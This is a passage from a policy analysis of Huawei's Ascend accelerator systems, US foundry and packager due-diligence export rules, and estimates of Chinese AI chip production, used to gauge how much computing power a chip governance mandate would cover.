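Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026. At full size, it would have 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and take up 1,000 square metres of floor. Its advertised speed of 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second is one chip's peak speed multiplied by 8,192.

A smaller version has shipped. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) describes the first public showing of a real machine in July, with 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 systems were in commercial use, and that it would start renting out 1,024-chip clusters on 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei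 Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a system for an October conference that also had 1,024 chips, with a stated maximum of 8,192. There is no public evidence so far that a customer has received the full system.

Huawei connects 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches. The shipped version is a single pod, so it doesn't test the top layer, where congestion is most likely. Each chip can put about 1 terabyte per second into the network, but Epoch AI notes that this doesn't guarantee the same speed between two distant chips. Huawei has not published the figures needed to work out that speed, such as how much data can flow between the two halves of the system.

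| System | Chips | Link per chip, one way | Full speed between any two chips | Computing power on paper (H100-equivalents) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes | 182 | In use |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes | 292 | In use |
| Atlas 950, one pod | 1,024 | 1.0 TB/s | No | 517 | In commercial use, according to Huawei |
| Atlas 950, full | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No | 4,140 | Announced |

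The comparison in the last two rows favors Huawei because Nvidia's customers also connect many racks, though with slower links. In his own comparison, Xu said the full Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next system but only 6.7 times the computing power. He counted each of Nvidia's logic dies separately, but by package count the Atlas would have 114 times as many.

Optical links also use a lot of power. Huawei says that in its next system, with 4,096 chips, new optical parts will replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. The savings alone come to about 134 watts per chip. Larger systems also fail more often. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a job on 8,192 chips would be interrupted about every six hours, compared with once a month on 72 chips.

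### What these systems can do for training and inference

Linking chips adds nothing to the total computing power outside a mandate. In the earlier estimate for 2026, coverage stays at 96 percent whether Huawei sells its Ascends singly or in pods. Linking does change how much of the remaining 4 percent a single job can use.

That could be enough for a large training run. Matching 100,000 H100s on paper would take about 198,000 Ascend 950s, or 24 full SuperPoDs. Huawei could supply that many chips from a fraction of one year's output if the government gave one project priority. The obstacles are software, reliability and communication between systems. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman found that, as of July 2025, Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only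 several thousand chips. Both cases predate the Atlas 950, so they are better evidence of past difficulty than of a lasting limit.

Inference is easier for these systems. Many large models consist of separate "experts", and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each weak chip holds and runs only a small part of the model. The chips must then exchange many small messages, which works well in a large, low-latency domain. Services can also run many independent copies of a model, with little communication between them.

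### Rules for whole systems

A threshold for individual chips already covers the Ascend 910C and 950, so a system rule would add little for CloudMatrix or the SuperPoD. It would make more difference for systems built from many weaker chips. A V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, which puts it outside ECCN 3A090. A new 14-nanometre chip with similar arithmetic performance could also fall outside it, although the bandwidth tests in AI OVERWATCH might cover the chip if it had fast stacked memory.

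A system rule could add up the TPP of all the accelerators connected by links above a certain speed. If the limit were 1 million, for example, it would apply at these sizes:

| Accelerator | TPP | Covered by 3A090 on its own | Number needed to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Yes | 19 |
| Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | Yes | 84 |
| Ascend 950 | 8,000 | Yes | 125 |
| V100 or similar | 2,000 | No | 500 |
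| One-sixth of an Ascend 950 | 1,333 | No | 750 |

Cutting an Ascend into small packages would therefore gain Huawei nothing, while a laboratory with a few dozen old accelerators would stay exempt.

It is hard to decide where a system ends. An operator could build groups of 100 Ascend 950s, with a total TPP of 800,000 per group, and connect the groups with links just below the specified speed. Training would slow down, but DeepSeek's use of H800s shows that good engineers can work around slower links. A rule that counted every accelerator available to one job would be harder to evade, but inspectors would need to know about the operator's software as well as its cables.

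A system rule would also have to reach beyond manufacturing, to the company that assembles the system or the data center operator. A foundry or packager doesn't know which cluster a chip will join, and after delivery an owner can connect two systems that are each legal. Huawei assembles the largest Ascend systems, so a rule that China rejects would still have no force over them.

Inference would be the largest gap. 陶 describes another Huawei product, the air-cooled Atlas 850E, which links up to 96 accelerators and fits into existing server rooms. If those accelerators were Ascend 950s, their combined TPP would be 768,000, below the example limit. An operator could run thousands of these systems separately and serve a very large number of users without owning a covered system. Lowering the limit to 500,000 would cover the 96-chip version, but the operator could then buy 62 chips at a time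 to stay under it.

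## The US scheme for approved designers and packagers

A limit on whole systems applies only after someone has connected the chips. Since January 2025, the United States has also tried to act earlier, when a foundry sends a die away for packaging. Under its foundry due diligence rule, the Commerce Department approves certain chip designers and packagers and treats advanced dies from other sources with suspicion. This is the closest thing yet to a working test of certified facilities, but it relies only on screening customers and counting transistors, and does not require a governance feature in any chip.

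### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

The rule came after Huawei, which lost access to TSMC in 2020, obtained millions of TSMC-made Ascend dies through other companies. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million, while CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts it at over 2 million, according to TrendForce. Press reports in late 2024 identified TSMC's customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

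Each 910C contains two of these dies, so 2.9 million could make 1.45 million accelerators. On paper, those would match about 1.1 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei's whole output in 2026. CSIS's industry sources said about 75 percent of 910Cs had come through advanced packaging. If that figure is a yield, the total falls to the equivalent of about 830,000 H100s. Either way, the leaked dies were equivalent to roughly a year of Huawei's production, and they came from a foundry that regulators would want to certify under any mandate.

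Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart multiple samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. The samples also contained an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that the company had since stopped making and selling the chips involved. The teardown is therefore good evidence of a stockpile but not of a new leak.

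Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to order other chips from TSMC, including network switches and the Kunpeng 930 server processor. TSMC's reply covered only the Ascend die, and the teardowns of the Kunpeng are disputed, so neither settles whether this is true.

### What a foundry has to presume

Before 2025, an order involving more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign that required the foundry to make further inquiries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) concluded that this rule was too weak. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits in ECCN 3A090, and customers could lie about performance. Some contracts might prevent a foundry from examining the design file, and even with the file, it is hard to work out a chip's performance.

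BIS therefore chose two things that manufacturers can check. The foundry knows which process it used, and the foundry and packager can together work out the number of transistors. BIS's explanation described Chinese buyers using intermediaries and shell companies, but did not name Huawei or TSMC.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. It applies when a foundry or packager wants to ship a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, or any logic chip with non-planar transistors. The company has to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter grade, and is meant for a data center. This covers a modern phone processor as well as an AI accelerator. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

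1. An approved or authorised designer provides a data sheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packager does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

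If none of these works, the company must follow the licence rules for a 3A090.a chip.

Approved designers are companies that the U.S. government has vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, but also Boeing and the payments company Block. Authorised designers have not been vetted, but qualify provisionally because they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and have no Chinese parent. They also have to let the foundry report on their orders.

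Each quarter, the foundry tells BIS who these designers are, which presumed or actual 3A090.a chips they bought and how many. It also submits a questionnaire about each designer, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. BIS gave foundries this job because very few foundries can make such chips, while there are many more designers and packagers.

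The rule would probably have stopped the Ascend orders if TSMC had applied it properly. A Chinese intermediary could not have used the first route. The 665-square-millimetre die would also have exceeded the limit of 30 billion transistors, because TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million into each square millimetre, or about 60 billion on a die that size. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence.

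An intermediary in Taiwan or Europe would have had a better chance, because the first route relies on the designer's own figures. According to TrendForce, CSIS warned that a white-listed company might be tempted by the profit to order dies for Huawei, and that Huawei could try the same approach at Samsung or Intel.

### Counting transistors

The quick way to estimate the number of transistors on a die is:

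approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

Multiplying the die area by the process's maximum transistor density usually overestimates the number of transistors. If the estimate is still below the limit, the manufacturer can be confident that the actual count is too. For close cases, the manufacturer can use software to count the transistors in the layout file. For example, if a process can fit 130 million transistors into a square millimetre, the estimate for a 250-square-millimetre die is 32.5 billion, which is over the limit, but the layout might contain only 24 billion.

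On TSMC's N3P process, with 224 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches 30 billion at about 134 square millimetres. That is close to the size of a large phone processor, so BIS included higher limits for later years:

| Finished package | Until the end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With HBM | 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Without HBM | 30 billion | 35 billion | 30 billion, as written | 40 billion |

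The drop in 2028 is probably a mistake. BIS specified 35 billion for shipments "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for 2029 or later, but nothing for 2028. Another passage has a more serious error. BIS wrote in its January 2025 explanation that manufacturers should presume that chips above the limits are controlled, but the text it published in February applies the presumption to chips below them. American regulators can correct this with guidance, but a similar error in an agreement between rivals could be much harder to fix.

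The transistor count is also a rough substitute for performance. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or nearly 200 per billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip would reach the 4,800 threshold with about 24 billion transistors. Because of its high performance density, it would fall under 3A090.a at a TPP of just 1,600, which would take about 8 billion transistors. The real figures would be higher because a small chip uses more of its area for connections. Still, a foundry could truthfully attest that an accelerator meeting the legal definition had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry would then no longer have to presume that the chip was controlled, even though it still would be.

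### Small dies in a large package

BIS was particularly concerned about what happens after a die leaves the foundry. Under the old guidance, a customer could order dies with 49 billion transistors each, just below the warning level, then hire a packager to join two of them into a device with 98 billion, more than an H100 has. The foundry would have seen only a die below that level, and the packager might have known little about what the die could do. Huawei's 910C also joins two dies, each of which can be used alone in the 910B.

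The 2025 rule deals with this by counting all the transistors in the finished package. The packager has to make the attestation, because it knows how many dies the package contains. If a manufacturing mandate required a governance feature only on dies above a certain size, a designer could order smaller dies without the feature and have a packager join them. To prevent this, the authority would have to require the feature on small dies as well, or make packagers responsible for the combined device.

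The scheme counts transistors per package, so it has the same gap as 3A090. A designer could connect several packages with 29 billion transistors each on one circuit board, and every attestation would be true.

### The approved packagers

BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) lists 24 approved packagers. They include the large independent companies ASE and Amkor, and chip manufacturers that also do packaging, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Smaller companies on the list include HT Micron in Brazil and KESM in Malaysia. Six of the 24 are Korean, according to 이's trade-press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026).

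To draw up the list, BIS looked for packagers that already handled advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside China and the other embargoed countries. BIS and other agencies then reviewed each company using public and government information. Packagers that apply later must describe their ownership and record-keeping. The reviewers consider their export record, business relationships and ability to prevent diversion, and decide whether a site visit is needed before approval. BIS can suspend or remove approved companies, which must report important changes.

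This falls far short of the continuous inspection that Aarne and Petrie propose for guarantee processors. BIS mainly decides whether it can trust a company's word, and it approves companies rather than individual plants. The second route requires the foundry to do its packaging outside the embargoed countries, but the third has no such condition, so an approved packager's plant in China seems to qualify.

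### Chinese packagers and their plants abroad

No Chinese packager is on the list, because BIS excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS reasons that such a company could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Because the test is ownership, it also excludes Chinese-owned plants outside China. JCET, China's largest packager, has plants in Singapore and South Korea that it acquired with STATS ChipPAC. Tongfu owns most of a former AMD plant in Penang, Malaysia, and Huatian controls Unisem, another Malaysian packager. None of these plants can provide the attestation for the third route, however good its records are.

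They can still do a lot of other work. AMD is an approved designer, and its data sheet overcomes the presumption for the packager as well as the foundry, so Tongfu's Penang plant can package AMD's ordinary processors. But for accelerators above the 3A090 limits, the licence exception that lets companies ship them between countries for manufacturing excludes any recipient with a Chinese parent.

SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET founded as a joint venture in 2014, faces tighter restrictions. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. JCET and Tongfu were not on that list when the foundry rule began. Another BIS rule would extend these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)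 keeps that rule on hold through 10 January 2027.

Chinese packagers can already do much of the packaging an accelerator needs. SJ Semiconductor offers packaging on a silicon interposer, the same basic arrangement as TSMC's CoWoS. Press reports in 2024 linked JCET and Tongfu to similar work for Huawei. Patel and colleagues report that both companies are also building capacity to make vertical connections through memory dies and stack the dies, which would let them turn wafers from the memory maker CXMT into HBM. Established memory makers do this work themselves, but in China several companies are competing to do it. Patel and colleagues therefore argue that controls on CXMT alone would leave it free to outsource the restricted steps.

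Quality is harder to judge. If the 75 percent figure for the 910C is a yield, one assembly in four failed, and each failure could waste two logic dies and their memory. Those losses matter because Huawei is short of both, but it still shipped hundreds of thousands of 910Cs. Huawei therefore doesn't seem to depend on foreign companies for packaging.

### What the industry objected to

*Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (March 2025) asks for several changes, including an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it argues are unlikely to be useful for training AI. With the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a chip that small could just meet the 3A090.a definition, and someone could join five of them in one package. But the association would accept an exemption limited to chips without HBM or comparable capabilities,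 such as fast connections to other dies. That limit would remove most of the danger.

The case for exempting prototypes is stronger. Foundries often print several customers' designs on one wafer so that the customers can share the cost, and each customer receives a few hundred dies. SIA suggested a limit of 600 loose dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. At 600 dies a run, Huawei would have needed more than 4,800 runs to obtain 2.9 million dies. SIA also wanted to exempt chips foundries make to test their own processes, since these return to the foundry after packaging.

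SIA wanted to exclude dummy transistors from the transistor count, since they do no computing and only help the manufacturer produce an even surface. The technical note to the rule refers to "both active and passive" transistors, which leaves the status of dummy transistors unclear. SIA also pointed out that companies that only test chips cannot verify the transistor count, even though BIS's criteria allow them to apply for approval. It also asked BIS to extend a parent company's approval to its subsidiaries, including packaging sites in China, arguing that foreign competitors would otherwise take their business.

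The most useful objection for a mandate is that a foundry using the third route needs the packager's attestation before it ships the die, when the packager has no finished package to examine and can only attest to a plan. A certificate for a governance feature in the package would have the same problem. An authority could let the foundry ship on the basis of the plan, then require the packager to account for every die and test the feature in the finished accelerators.

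BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 extra licence applications a year. This suggests that most chips would avoid needing a licence through one of the three routes, although companies would still have to pay to gather the evidence.

### What is in force in December 2026

The foundry rule remains in force and has become stricter, but the policy around it has changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going to almost any country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), describes a long period of doubt about which related provisions still applied.

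BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, formally withdrew the AI Diffusion rule. It kept the presumption about advanced logic chips, but the foundry's and packager's transistor counts can no longer overcome it if the designer is in China or another country of concern, or has its ultimate parent there. The same now applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

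| Designer | Own data sheet | Foundry's transistor count | Approved packager's transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the approved list, such as Nvidia | Accepted | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unlisted company based in Taiwan, with no parent in an affected country | Accepted if authorised | Accepted | Accepted |
| Unlisted company based in Singapore | Not accepted | Not accepted since November 2026 | Not accepted since November 2026 |
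| Company with a Chinese parent | Not accepted | Not accepted since November 2026 | Not accepted since November 2026 |

The scheme aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and ordering them from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. By closing this route, BIS has in effect accepted that an accurate transistor count isn't enough when it distrusts the customer.

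The end of the AI Diffusion rule may have weakened the presumption elsewhere. Under that rule, a chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a needed a licence for any destination. The requirement now depends again on the country and the companies involved, so a die going from Taiwan to a packager in Japan for a European designer would apparently not need a licence, even if nobody had overcome the presumption.

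Authorised designers were originally due to lose that status on 13 April 2026 unless they had applied for full approval. A few days beforehand, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process the applications. After that date, an applicant can remain authorised for only 180 days from the day it applied, so a company that applies on the last day would have until 29 June 2027. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and add 20 approved designers.

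The November changes could also affect production at SMIC. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Oppo and Xiaomi had phone processors made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. Xiaomi says its 2025 processor has 19 billion transistors, so a foundry or approved packager could have cleared it under the original rule. The same chip would now need a licence. If the U.S. government refuses such licences, Chinese phone companies may turn to SMIC and compete with Huawei for wafers. The rule could then slow Ascend production without applying to those chips directly, at least until SMIC expands. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

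### From counting transistors to certifying packagers

BIS set the scheme up quickly. It published the rule on 16 January 2025 with 24 packagers already approved, and companies had to comply from 31 January. That speed is encouraging for a mandate, but the packagers had to do little beyond reporting a number they could work out from their normal records. To certify a governance feature, they would have to install it, protect its keys, test it and let inspectors watch. The list still had 24 names in November 2026, so there is little evidence of how well the government can vet newcomers.

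The approved companies have a strong reason to be honest, because if BIS removed a packager from the list, some of its customers would have to go elsewhere or apply for licences. The same pressure would probably work for a mandate, as long as the packager depended on customers in member countries. But BIS has published no figures on false attestations or diverted dies, so nobody outside the government can tell how well the scheme works. The lack of newer TSMC dies in the 910C teardown is weak evidence that it works, because TSMC had stopped the orders before the rule existed.

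Some version of the scheme would still be useful alongside a mandate. Suppose Huawei obtained another 2.9 million dies from TSMC in 2026 and used them all in 910Cs. If none had the governance feature, coverage of new computing power would fall from the earlier estimate of 96 percent to about 92 percent. Building the feature into the die would prevent this, but if the feature were added during packaging, the mandate would need to stop foundries from sending powerful dies to uncertified packagers, which is close to what BIS does now.

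The scheme offers no such control when SMIC makes the die and SJ Semiconductor packages it for Huawei. All three are already on the Entity List, so the United States has little more to threaten them with. JCET and Tongfu have more to lose because they serve foreign customers, and American pressure might persuade them to turn down work on Huawei's Ascend chips. But Huawei could send that work to SJ Semiconductor. The American scheme excludes these packagers because of who owns them, but an international mandate would have to include and inspect them.

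## Production estimates for SMIC and Huawei

If a mandate doesn't cover China's plants, the computing power it would miss depends mainly on how many accelerators SMIC and Huawei finish. Huawei doesn't publish that number, so outside analysts estimate it from memory supplies, wafer capacity and reports about customers.

### How Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Ascend production on memory, because memory is the input Huawei has most trouble getting in 2026. It adds up Huawei's sources of memory, matches each source to the Ascend version it fits, and calculates how many chips that memory could be enough for. The model assumes Huawei can get enough logic dies and packaging to match.

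To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. The total can be rebuilt from the published parts:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
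| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The 910C row assumes 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Other published speeds would change the total by less than 2 percent.

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 530,000 H100-equivalents. From that base, the number of chips rises by 88 percent in 2026, but their total computing power rises by only 66 percent because the Ascend 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C.

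Epoch AI uses a similar model for Nvidia, based on the company's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch puts at 52 percent in 2026. The model estimates 5.9 million chips, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin GPUs, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s.

### How well the estimates agree

Most analysts' figures for 2025 are close. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascends, and the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI's 2025 figure synthesizes other analysts' work and relies heavily on Patel and colleagues. The U.S. Commerce Department gave a much lower figure of 200,000, but it may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply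 chain.

The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts 2.12 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese vendors, more than half of them from Huawei. That puts Huawei above 1.06 million, which is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate but doesn't confirm it.

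Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips and the much lower one from Patel and colleagues differ mostly in what they include. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese-made memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips with that memory, and the rest of its 1.5 million use slower memory, old stock or smuggled parts.

Huawei's count of more than 1,000 linked 910C systems allows a rough check of the production estimates. If each system had the full 384 chips, together they would contain about 384,000, a little over a third of the 910Cs estimated for 2025 and 2026. That share is plausible because Huawei also sells smaller servers, but the company did not give the size of the systems, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

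Epoch AI's estimates for other companies show how far off such models can be. Its model put Nvidia's Blackwell shipments through October 2025 at 2.54 million, about 15 percent below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later reported. If the estimate for Huawei were too low by the same factor, Huawei would produce about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is slightly beyond the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, where Huawei's computing power reaches 6 percent of Nvidia's.

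### The coverage sum

In the earlier example, where every Nvidia accelerator made in 2026 carries the feature and no Ascend does, coverage is 80 percent by units and 96 percent by computing power. With the higher figure of 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Huawei, coverage by computing power would still be about 94 percent. Huawei would be a major global producer only if the estimates were off by much more than any of the errors described above.

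Other Chinese designers lower the result slightly. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, and Epoch AI rates each at 0.26 of an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes a plan to more than triple the company's output, but reports that only about 20 percent of the largest dies SMIC makes for it work. If DIGITIMES's total is right and Huawei makes 1.5 million chips, all other Chinese vendors together would make about 620,000. If each chip matched the Siyuan 590, those would add only about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

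TSMC makes the main accelerators for Google, AMD and Amazon, so certifying TSMC would bring all three under the mandate and raise its coverage. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Worldwide, leaving out Google would reduce coverage far more than leaving out Huawei. A mandate that covered everyone except Huawei would have reached 97 percent of that quarter's computing power, and one that covered only Nvidia would have reached about 66 percent.

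| What is counted | With the feature | Without it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 80% |
| Chips from Nvidia and all Chinese vendors, 2026 | 5.9 million | 2.1 million | 74% |
| H100-equivalents from Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 23 million | 0.88 million | 96% |
| H100-equivalents from Nvidia and all Chinese vendors, 2026 | 23 million | 1.04 million | 96% |
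| H100-equivalents from the five largest makers, last quarter of 2025 | 4.4 million | 0.13 million | 97% |
| Accelerator cards shipped in China, 2025 | 2.4 million | 1.65 million | 59% |

The quarterly figure for Huawei is almost exactly a quarter of Epoch AI's total for the year, so it probably comes from dividing that total evenly across the four quarters. Epoch AI doesn't track accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Intel or several start-ups. It thinks these accelerators make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

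### Coverage inside China

The last row of the table looks very different because it covers only China. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports IDC's estimate that about 4 million accelerator cards shipped there in 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, AMD about 160,000 and Chinese vendors 1.65 million. After Huawei, the largest Chinese vendor was Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with 265,000, followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 116,000 each. Assuming that all the Chinese vendors used uncertified plants, only 59 percent of the cards would have carried the feature even if every foreign card had.

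Coverage may have been lower still by computing power, the reverse of the world pattern. If all 2.2 million Nvidia cards had been H20s, each with 15 percent of an H100's computing power, they would have matched 330,000 H100s, against 530,000 for Huawei's Ascends. Coverage of the two companies' chips would then have been 38 percent. IDC's totals don't separate Nvidia's models, and any stronger chips among them, including smuggled ones, would raise the figure.

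Coverage inside China would also depend heavily on American export policy. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so Chinese customers would have to import about 880,000 of them to match Huawei's output for 2026. If the United States allowed none and stopped smuggling, almost every new accelerator in China would lack the feature. But Chinese companies also use computing power abroad. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could rent Blackwell GPUs there from Oracle and Google, and a mandate would cover those chips.

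The uncovered chips appear to stay almost entirely in China. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt but can't make enough chips to meet demand. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supply. The chips outside the mandate would therefore be concentrated in the country that other members would most want to verify, which a worldwide average doesn't show.

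### Why wafer capacity overstates finished chips

SMIC's capacity suggests a much larger Chinese industry. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. The number of whole dies on a round wafer is roughly:

dies per wafer = wafer area ÷ die area − π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area)

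A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 143 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. About 64 would work at the 45 percent yield in the earlier example, and about 29 at the 20 percent yield reported for Cambricon's largest dies.

If SMIC devoted 60,000 wafers a month to these dies for a year, it would get 21 million to 46 million good ones. Each Ascend 950 needs two, so that would be enough for 10 million to 23 million accelerators, equivalent to 5 million to 12 million H100s. Coverage against Nvidia would fall to between 66 and 82 percent.

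Huawei finishes fewer accelerators than SMIC's capacity alone would allow. SMIC also makes phone processors, which Patel and colleagues think are better business because small dies yield well. Packaging ruins some of the dies that pass their tests, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of earlier Ascends survived it. The main limit is memory, because a logic die can't become a finished accelerator without a suitable supply of it. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies for about 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but Huawei to finish only 805,000 Ascends, even with dies from TSMC in stock. They calculated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

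Working backwards from Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascends gives the same answer. Those chips need about 2.1 million of the smaller dies and 860,000 of the 910C's larger ones. If SMIC made them all, it would use about 6,000 wafers a month at the yields in the earlier example, or 11,000 if only 20 percent of the dies worked. That is 10 to 18 percent of its estimated advanced capacity for 2026. Low yields make Ascends expensive but don't seem to be what limits production.

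The 96 percent figure is less robust than its narrow range suggests, because the range describes a year in which memory is scarce. If memory were no longer scarce, SMIC could raise its output of Ascend dies several times over by shifting wafers from phone chips. Patel and colleagues also cite reports that Huawei's own new plants could together exceed SMIC's production in 2026.

### SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026

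凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports that SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter, up from 93.7 percent in the second. Capacity reached 1.117 million wafers a month, and revenue rose to $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier.

That last figure is in 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the 12-inch wafers used for accelerators. It equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers, so the 60,000 in Patel and colleagues' estimate would be 12 percent of the total. During the quarter, SMIC added monthly capacity equivalent to about 9,000 12-inch wafers. If all of that were on advanced lines, it would matter a great deal for Ascend production, but the total doesn't show which processes the new lines run.

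The revenue figures are just as hard to interpret. Smartphone chips fell from 21.5 percent of wafer revenue to 14.3 percent in a year, which would fit a shift of advanced wafers from phones to AI, but most kinds of phone chip don't need an advanced process. The AI-related products that co-CEO Zhao Haijun credited for the strong quarter were memory, controller and BCD (typically power-management) chips, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. These chips support AI accelerators but are not accelerators.

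Zhao also described an industry view that chip capacity will be severely short in 2027 and stay short until at least mid-2028. If so, Huawei would face more competition for SMIC's wafers just as its memory supply improves.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Huawei would produce just under 1 million if it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. That is barely more than its 2026 total, because the 2026 total also includes chips with slower memory and chips made with stockpiled and smuggled parts. The 2028 projection is therefore a baseline for what China could sustain alone, and any other supply would add to it.

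| Year and assumption | Huawei (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia (H100-equivalents) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | 23 million | 96% |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million | 99% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory added | 11 million | Nearly 100 million | 90% |
| 2030, optimistic case for China | 12–18 million | Held at the 2028 level | 85–89% |

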